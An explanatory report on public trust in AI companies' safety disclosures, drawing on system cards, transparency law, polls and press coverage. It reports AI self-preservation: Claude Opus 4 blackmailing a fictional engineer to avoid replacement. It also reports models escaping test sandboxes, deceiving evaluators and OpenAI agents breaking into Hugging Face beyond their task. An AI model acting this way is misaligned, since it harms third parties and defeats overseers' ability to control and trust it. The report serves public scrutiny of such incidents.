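# Public trust in AI safety evidence: company disclosure and organised doubt

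## What is AI safety evidence, and what does it mean to trust it?

AI safety evidence is the published record of how dangerous an AI model might be, how its developer tested it, and what has gone wrong with it in use. Most of it comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others release technical documents with their new systems and occasionally publish an account of a failure. Outside testers, regulators and journalists add to the record, though they often depend on access that these companies grant.

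Most people cannot repeat a test of an AI model's biological-weapons knowledge or inspect a company's servers. They have to decide how much to believe people who know more than they do and have a product to sell, while groups on several sides spend money to sway them. Researchers have studied this problem for decades with vaccines, climate change, tobacco and official statistics. They have run few experiments on AI safety disclosures, so claims about public trust in AI safety evidence often rely on research into those older subjects.

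### The documents

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card dated 7 October, includes sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file), mental health, hallucinations, obedience to restrictions and deception of users. In a risk report, a developer argues at greater length for an overall danger rating, either for one model or for everything it runs.

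An incident report describes a harmful or unauthorised event involving an AI system, and the developer, an outside evaluator or an authority may write it. Outsiders also count incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and a separate OECD monitor reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. These counts rise when more people use AI and more reporters write about it, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous any one system is. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also pointed out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the database covers tangible harms from deployed systems and leaves out vulnerabilities and near misses.

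Kolt and his co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, proposed that developers also report their risk assessments and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. The public would get whatever those recipients passed on.

### One system card, sorted

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is a typical recent example. In its summary, the company reports test results, draws conclusions from them and describes what it is doing or will do about the risks, often within one paragraph. The table separates some of these statements by type.

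| Claim about Claude Opus 5.5 | Kind | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| In agent tests it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared | Measured result | Try similar requests, but only with the production safeguards switched on |
| A variant with reduced safety training ran simulated influence campaigns better than Claude Opus 5 | Measured result | Nothing, without access to that variant |
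| It can help with known chemical and biological weapons (level CB-1) but not novel ones (CB-2) | Judgement | Compare it with other experts' tests; dispute where the line sits |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is "low" | Judgement | Read the argument in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report |
| It ships with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models | Promise about safeguards | Probe the public model for gaps |
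| A wider safety margin against jailbreaks is temporary, while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms | Promise | Wait |

A safety test gives a definite result, but deciding how much risk that result implies takes judgement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, against 39% for the older Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic's rating of the risk of unsafe behaviour as "low" cannot be calculated from the 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards, also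 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Outside testers can narrow the gap. The UK AI Security Institute, the firm Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. But outside testers don't always settle the matter. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures showed no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own development. By November, METR had estimated that AI research inside the company had sped up by about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The commentator thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given such an estimate, Anthropic could not confidently say that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its threshold. METR's estimate concerned a different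 internal model, which weakens the objection somewhat. Still, when an estimate is this close to the threshold of 2 and its upper end is above it, whether a model has crossed the threshold is a matter of opinion.

Some of these opinions don't flatter the company that gives them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reported that OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

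Promises need a different kind of checking, because the evidence arrives later and the wording matters. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a correction to the card's description of a commitment made with an earlier model. The card first applied the commitment to "all future models" above a certain capability. The corrected text, which matches the original promise, says "all future frontier models", and the added word excludes some models. Companies also change the commitments themselves. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2026 safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. No company in the index scored above a C+.

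### What the law now requires

Until recently, nearly all of this was voluntary in the United States. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach based on published information, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation (testing by a body other than the developer) and a system for reporting harms. California then passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

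Under SB 53, a company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and may include it in a system card. Companies with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish the safety framework they follow, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they don't have to use any. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These reports are not public, but the office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

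The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Most of the information they require, including technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, reports of serious incidents, goes to regulators or to businesses that build on the models. Providers' main obligation to the public is to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI as of March 2026. Of the five summaries they could find, mostly from open-source developers, four met the standard. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply, which explains some of the missing summaries but not those for newer models.

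New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

That leaves companies to decide whether to publish much of what a sceptical outsider would ask for first, including the test questions and code, the raw results, and a full account when something goes wrong.

### How much companies disclose

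The broadest measure of disclosure by AI developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has compiled since 2023. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on what happens after release. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six more from public sources. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest the scores or clarify the answers, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

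The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Part of this decline comes from changes to the Index itself. Only nine of the 100 indicators carried over unchanged, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Four low-scoring companies also entered the Index for the first time. Without them, the remaining nine average about 49, which closes roughly half the gap to the year before. But some of the decline reflects a real loss of openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and that Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5. Companies also cooperated less, with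 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

For safety evidence, the detailed results matter more than the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat those tests. Three published evidence on whether their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability scores help sell a product, while risk findings may lead to lawsuits.

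A point on the Index shows that a company published information, but the scorers did not test whether that information was true. They scored the flagship models of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so the results predate SB 53 and every card discussed above.

Most large companies use AI without building frontier models, and they disclose even less than the developers that build them. In August 2026 the nonprofit Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies on nine subjects, including board oversight, data protection, human oversight and effects on jobs. *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 498 of them, nearly half, disclosed nothing on any of the nine. Board oversight was the most common disclosure, at 26%, and for 119 companies it was the only one. Ten per cent published a policy that explicitly addressed preventing harm, deception or manipulation.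 Only Salesforce covered all nine subjects. The review concerns corporate governance in general, and a company could do well in it without publishing any model tests.

### Trust, acceptance and trustworthiness

A reader of the Opus 5.5 card may believe its "low" rating for catastrophic risk, which is trust in a claim. She may also think Anthropic is an unreliable source on its own products and believe the rating only because outside testers came to a similar view, in which case her trust in the source is low. Whether she keeps using Claude at work or backs a law to restrict it is a question of acceptance, meaning support for the product, policy or action at issue. People often use products they distrust, so acceptance is weak evidence of trust.

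Trustworthiness, unlike trust and acceptance, is a property of Anthropic. The company is trustworthy if it has the competence, honesty and good will to deserve a reader's reliance. A poll of readers can measure their trust and acceptance, but not the company's trustworthiness.

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill used this difference to argue that the aim should be well-placed trust. She thought that public debate about a "crisis of trust", which usually ends in a call to restore trust, had the wrong aim. Trusting the untrustworthy is a mistake, sometimes a serious one, and so is refusing to trust people who deserve it. She also doubted that publishing more would lead to well-placed trust, since openness can end secrecy without ending deception, and people gain little from information they cannot assess. She was writing about professions, public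 bodies and the press, but her argument fits a long AI system card fairly well. It also applies to critics. Organised doubt, a funded effort to make evidence of harm look weaker than it is, does damage by drawing trust away from sources that deserve it.

Well-placed trust is hard to measure. A survey can show that average trust rose, but not whether it should have, because nobody knows the right answer about catastrophic risk from AI. Experimenters can partly solve this problem by showing some people strong evidence and others weak evidence, then checking whether people trust the strong evidence more.

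A fall in trust can be correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a developer contains its test models securely. She estimates that a developer with good containment reports an escape in one year out of 20, and a developer with poor containment in one year out of two. Now the developer reports an escape. Even if the report is prompt, complete and honest, her confidence in the containment should drop to 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5), or about 47%, by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

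Anthropic's ratings changed in a similar way in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low". By 1 September, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had disclosed incidents involving its models, and the rating had risen to "low". Anyone who had relied on the July wording had good reason to rely on it less. It is harder to say how the change should affect trust in Anthropic itself. An honest developer would raise its risk rating publicly, as Anthropic did, but a developer with better control of its models might not have needed to.

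## How far does the public trust AI companies on safety?

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 3% had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. In December, Ludwig (2026) similarly reported in *Key finding*, for the Pew Research Center, that few Americans had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests.

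Questions specifically about safety get similar answers. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults the same week, people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

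Some polls that seem to be about trust in AI companies actually measure opinions about the pace of AI development. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Some leaders of AI companies also want a slowdown, so a person could answer "too fast" because she believes them.

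### What people distrust

Pollsters rarely ask separately about a company's competence, honesty and good will. CBS News (2026) came close to asking about good will in May, when it polled 2,064 adults on what AI companies were trying to achieve. It found that 78% thought the companies were encouraging AI's use to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they were doing so to replace human workers. But 71% thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. These figures imply that at least 49% of respondents thought the companies were seeking both more power and scientific and medical advances.

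YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026), a British question from 25 September, covers companies' competence to control their models and stop people from using them to hack confidential data. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), an American question from 13 November, does not separate competence from honesty. Someone who gives AI leaders a low rating may think they are liars, or may think they are sincere but not competent. A system card with good test results might reassure someone who doubts the leaders' competence, but not someone who thinks they are liars and so doesn't believe the results.

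It is also unclear whether people trust some AI leaders much more than others. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine industry figures to act responsibly on AI. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 75% did not trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei, compared with roughly 70% for OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who did best. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,566 registered voters that put them in a different order. Unfavourable ratings exceeded favourable ones by 3 points for Nadella, 33 for Amodei, 51 for Altman and 66 for Zuckerberg. The two polls covered different age groups and asked different questions, and many respondents may have barely heard of the executives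 they were rating.

In a post that Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". O'Neill thought the phrase "crisis of trust" had sent public debate in the wrong direction. Amodei wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that go back decades, and he doubted that a publicity campaign could change their minds.

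In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans had positive net trust in themselves (+16), their families (+7) and their friends (+5), and negative net trust in everyone else on the list, from AI companies to news organisations. Distrust of the industry's leaders on AI also predates the incidents of 2026. In July 2023, 82% of 1,001 voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The difference between that 82% and Quinnipiac's 74% doesn't show that trust has recovered, because many people who trust an executive in other ways still wouldn't let him write his own rules.

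### Whom they would rather trust

In the largest survey on this subject, AI companies came last among the institutions that people trusted to make decisions about AI. Anthropic (2026), which has a stake in the answer, commissioned the survey from YouGov for a series called the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and the margin of error was 0.6 percentage points.

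Other pollsters have asked who should run advanced AI, who should write the rules and who should settle disputes. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June.

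| Survey | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, international bodies 20%, state and local government 19%, AI companies 15% |
| Sargent and colleagues, spring 2025 | Whom would you trust most to manage and operate advanced AI? | "None of the above" was the most common answer. Of those who chose an option, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership |
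| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| CNBC poll in TechRadar, 2026, ages 18–34 | Who should establish rules for AI? | Federal government 40%, an independent expert body 36%, AI shouldn't be regulated 8% |

AI companies do badly in surveys of public trust. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which wants to slow AI development, asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents put international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations in the top three places and AI companies fourth. A survey by a company that builds AI produced similar rankings, so sponsorship probably doesn't explain the result.

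Independent experts do well partly because they are unnamed, so people can imagine whichever expert they would trust, whereas they may already dislike the leaders or records of AI companies and the federal government. A real testing organisation such as METR, which needs companies' cooperation to test unreleased models, might score much lower than 43% once people knew how it worked.

Attitudes to government are more awkward. In Anthropic's survey 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Two-thirds of the adults in CBS's May poll thought that government policy probably or certainly would not make sure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Among the voters in the Veleonis poll, 58% favoured more federal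 regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to do it responsibly. (Veleonis is a consultancy that advises business leaders on public opinion, so it gains if they find such numbers alarming.)

These answers are consistent if people want someone to have power over AI companies but don't want a single body to have all of it. The partnerships in the RAND survey fit that preference, and in September CBS found that Americans preferred that companies and government share responsibility. Sargent and colleagues were struck by how popular multinational partnerships were among people who also cared about beating China. In their survey, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10.

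### How many people have no opinion

Verasight also asked about a specific case, in which people chose whether they trusted the US government or the company, Anthropic, more to determine whether a model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Most respondents therefore expressed no preference, a fact that would be lost in a report that Americans trust the government over Anthropic by two to one.

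In the Verasight survey, 43% of respondents thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, and 15% thought the companies had both aims equally. A third said they did not have enough information to judge.

When Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies, only about 2% gave no answer. Some of this gap comes from the format, because people are more likely to say they don't know when a pollster offers that option. But people can also distrust an executive such as Mark Zuckerberg on general grounds without having a view on his company's tests, and most have probably never read a system card.

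Ignorance and distrust are hard to separate in some of the other results. Sargent and colleagues reasonably treat "none of the above" as giving no opinion, but respondents who trusted nobody on the list would have chosen it too. Veleonis explicitly combines the two. Asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters either chose none or were unsure. Google came first with 10%.

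### Before and after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If those disclosures damaged public trust, the autumn polls might show lower trust than the spring polls.

Quinnipiac has asked twice this year whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in 2025, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. In September the figure was 53%. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, however, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March.

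Neither change is large enough to distinguish from sampling error, though polls of this size could easily miss a real shift of three points in either direction. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and the rise was 3. Quinnipiac's March poll reached 1,397 adults by phone with a margin of 3.3 points, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. If the margin was similar in September, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, and the change was 2.

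The 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's figure between 2025 and March 2026 is too large to be sampling error, and it came before the summer. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened this year, most sharply among young adults, after two years of improvement.

Even a large jump in September would not have shown the effect of disclosure, because too much else was happening. In the weeks around the Reuters/Ipsos poll, an Anthropic researcher quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, and data centres became an issue in the midterm elections. In that poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. Neither pollster had a comparison group of people who had missed the summer's news. Both repeated questions were also about AI's effects, which people can fear without thinking worse of the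 companies.

An incident can also affect trust separately from the company's disclosure of it. If trust had fallen by ten points after OpenAI reported the break-in, people might have been reacting to the break-in itself, in which case trust would have fallen as far or further if a journalist had found out first. Before-and-after polls cannot separate these effects, because people learn about the event and the company's account of it at about the same time.

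The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) has a better design for measuring change. It surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March, when 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. It then surveyed 1,320 people between 16 June and 19 July, nearly all of them from the first group. Returning to the same people removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample each time. However, the second round ended before most of the disclosures.

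The public may have had little trust in AI companies to lose. In a Quinnipiac poll, 45% of Americans said they had no trust at all in AI leaders, so nothing the companies disclose next can lower their rating on that scale.

### Britain and elsewhere

British opinion of AI companies is no better. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of Britons have an unfavourable opinion of them, compared with 64% for social media companies, 54% for energy utilities, 52% for arms manufacturers and 50% for Big Tech. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than any of these. The figures measure favourability rather than trust, though the two presumably go together most of the time.

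Opinion of AI companies in Britain varies more with AI use than with party or gender. Among people who use AI daily, 41% had a favourable view of the companies and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of people who had never used AI had an unfavourable view. People who already like AI companies are more likely to use their products, so this gap doesn't show that familiarity builds trust. Frequent users may also be more trusting in general. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were more trusting of AI companies and of every other institution on the list. These included the state government, which using a chatbot is unlikely to make people trust more.

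Using AI does not necessarily make people better judges of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,154 US adults. The researcher Ognyanova, commenting on the survey, said that using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

There is less evidence comparing a wider range of countries. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a research centre's review of surveys, found general support for managing and regulating AI, but often only low to middling trust in tech companies or governments to do it well. Confidence in governments varies widely between countries. In a study of 17 countries that the accounting firm KPMG published in 2023, 86% of people in China and 70% in India were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, against 49% in the United States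 and 45% in Britain. Some people in China may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they lacked confidence. The figures are also three years old, but they are a reason not to assume that the distrust found in the United States and Britain in 2026 holds everywhere.

### Support for disclosure

A large majority of Americans want AI companies to publish their safety results. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review of those systems before deployment. When Quinnipiac asked in September, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

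The design of these polls may have affected the exact numbers. Verasight's four possible answers on disclosure, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, so people evidently could not say they were unsure. When the same survey gave them that choice on other questions, between a third and just over half of them took it. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the advocacy group Demand Progress, included an "unsure" option when it asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Seventy-six per cent said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. The published results list that question straight after one about AI being used to develop weapons or blackmail people. If the group asked them in that order, some people may have said yes because the previous question had frightened them. Still, opposition was at most 12% in all three polls,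 and no plausible correction would turn the majority into a minority.

People are less united when they have to choose between measures. Anthropic asked Americans to pick the three that would do most to make sure AI serves humanity's interests. Legal liability for harm was chosen by 47%, putting safety ahead of growth by 44%, and independent watchdogs with real power by 29%. Someone can support independent review in the Verasight survey and still leave it out of their top three.

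All these polls measure trust in companies and support for rules, not whether people believe the documents companies publish. Some of the 74% of Americans with little or no trust in AI leaders may still believe the figures in a system card, and most of the 24% with more trust have very likely never heard of one.

Support for disclosure is even weaker evidence of its effects. Someone who suspects a company of hiding bad test results has reason to want them published, but reading them might confirm the suspicion. To find out whether publication raises trust, researchers have to show a disclosure to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' trust in the company.

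## What reaches the public when a company publishes a safety finding?

Most people who know that an AI model once tried to blackmail an engineer probably learned it from a headline, or from a post by someone who had seen the headline, rather than from a system card. A company's disclosure affects public trust mainly through other people's summaries, which can leave out the conditions needed to interpret the finding.

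Three cases show how a safety finding can change on its way to the public: the blackmail test that Anthropic published in May 2025, its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. They don't show how often this happens, because all three were big stories and most findings in system cards are not.

### The blackmail test

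The test is on page 28 of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Testers asked Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

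Anthropic also reported that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The testers therefore designed the scenario to leave it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models, and wrote that they did not appear to reflect a tendency in ordinary use.

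"Rare" and "84%" can both be true, because 84% is the blackmail rate in one scenario that the testers built to draw out blackmail, while "rare" describes how often the model did such things across all the testing. A reader who sees only the percentage could easily mistake it for the chance that Claude will blackmail someone who uses it at work, which neither term measures.

The early news stories were mostly accurate below the headline. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, put the words "fictional test" in the summary at the top. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional and that the model had not started with blackmail. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* summarised the test well in one sentence, telling readers that it was fictional and left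 the model no ethical alternatives. But its headline wrongly identified the target as the model's real creators, when it was an engineer at an invented company.

IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* opens with the question of what happens when a system designed to follow instructions "begins to resist". The opening omits that the testers had instructed the model to think about its own goals.

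PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* was the most misleading headline, although the article's two quotations were accurate. The article gave the 84% figure without the test conditions, then added that an independent researcher had found that the model "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model" it had studied. That researcher was Apollo Research, a firm Anthropic had hired, and it had tested an early version of Opus 4, saved partway through training. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic believed that the results came largely, but not entirely, from the version's excessive willingness to obey harmful instructions, a fault that later training had mostly fixed.

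Apollo was describing an earlier version of the model, but PC Gamer's readers would have thought it meant the one on sale. A sceptic can still object to Anthropic's account, because the company had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on its own tests of similar scenarios to judge that the released version behaved roughly like other models.

The finding was also worth reporting. When given the chance, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often than its predecessors, which also did so in a noticeable fraction of runs. People have good reason to want to know what a model does when it has no acceptable options left, as long as someone tells them that the test examined this situation.

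### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. It gave the model to a small group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, whose 11 outside members at launch included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic believed the model's abilities "could reshape cybersecurity". The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's main evidence in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*: Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

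Hardly anyone could check this claim, though it had no elaborate test conditions for a journalist to leave out. Glasswing partners could try the model, but everyone else had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners chose to publish. The system card did not solve this problem. Dora (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos Preview?*, a post for a company that sells access to AI models, described spending two days on the announcement, a technical blog post and the 244-page card, all of which came from Anthropic.

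Anthropic had a good reason to hold back the details, because a public list of unrepaired flaws in every major browser would greatly help attackers. But a company with much weaker evidence could give the same reason. Claims like this get easier to check with time, as software makers repair the flaws and can safely describe them. Anthropic has also widened access since April, and security teams can now apply for one of three levels.

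In the meantime, only the phrase "the company says" protects readers, and writers can easily drop it. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, an opinion piece published in Forbes the day after the announcement, Carvão (2026) correctly attributed the claim about thousands of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. In the next sentence, he called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in his own voice. That description depends on the claim about vulnerabilities, so he endorsed what he had just attributed to the company. Willison was more guarded. He presented the model's abilities as Anthropic's claim and wrote only that restricting the model sounded necessary to him.

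### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The public learned about this in stages. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system whose model and operator it did not know. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility five days later. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published a separate investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

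| Date in 2026 | Who | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent system broke in and took credentials and some internal data; the company had told the police |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models did it during a cybersecurity test, with some safeguards switched off |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models also used four accounts on four other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May |
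| 26 August | OpenAI, 37 pages | Staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood, 91 pages | About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack |

OpenAI was slow to realise that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert flagged strange activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this his favourite detail.

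#### "Went rogue"

Within a day of OpenAI's admission, much of the press was using the phrase "went rogue". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, attributed the phrase to the company, as did TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI models went rogue and hacked another company*. Cameron's (2026) Scientific American article, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, added that the agent "ran amok". OpenAI's statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and did not contain the word "rogue".

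This was wrong as a quotation but fairly accurate as a description. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. In reasoning that OpenAI later published, one agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." In July, Fortune (2026) ran a more reassuring but less accurate subheading, saying that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

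"Went rogue" has a different fault, which is that it puts the blame on the agents. Gina Neff, who heads a technology research centre at Cambridge, put it on the company. According to Capital FM's *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack*, she told BBC radio that it looked as if OpenAI hadn't made its sandbox secure enough. (Another expert in the same story wondered whether OpenAI was chasing publicity.)

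#### Why the agents did it

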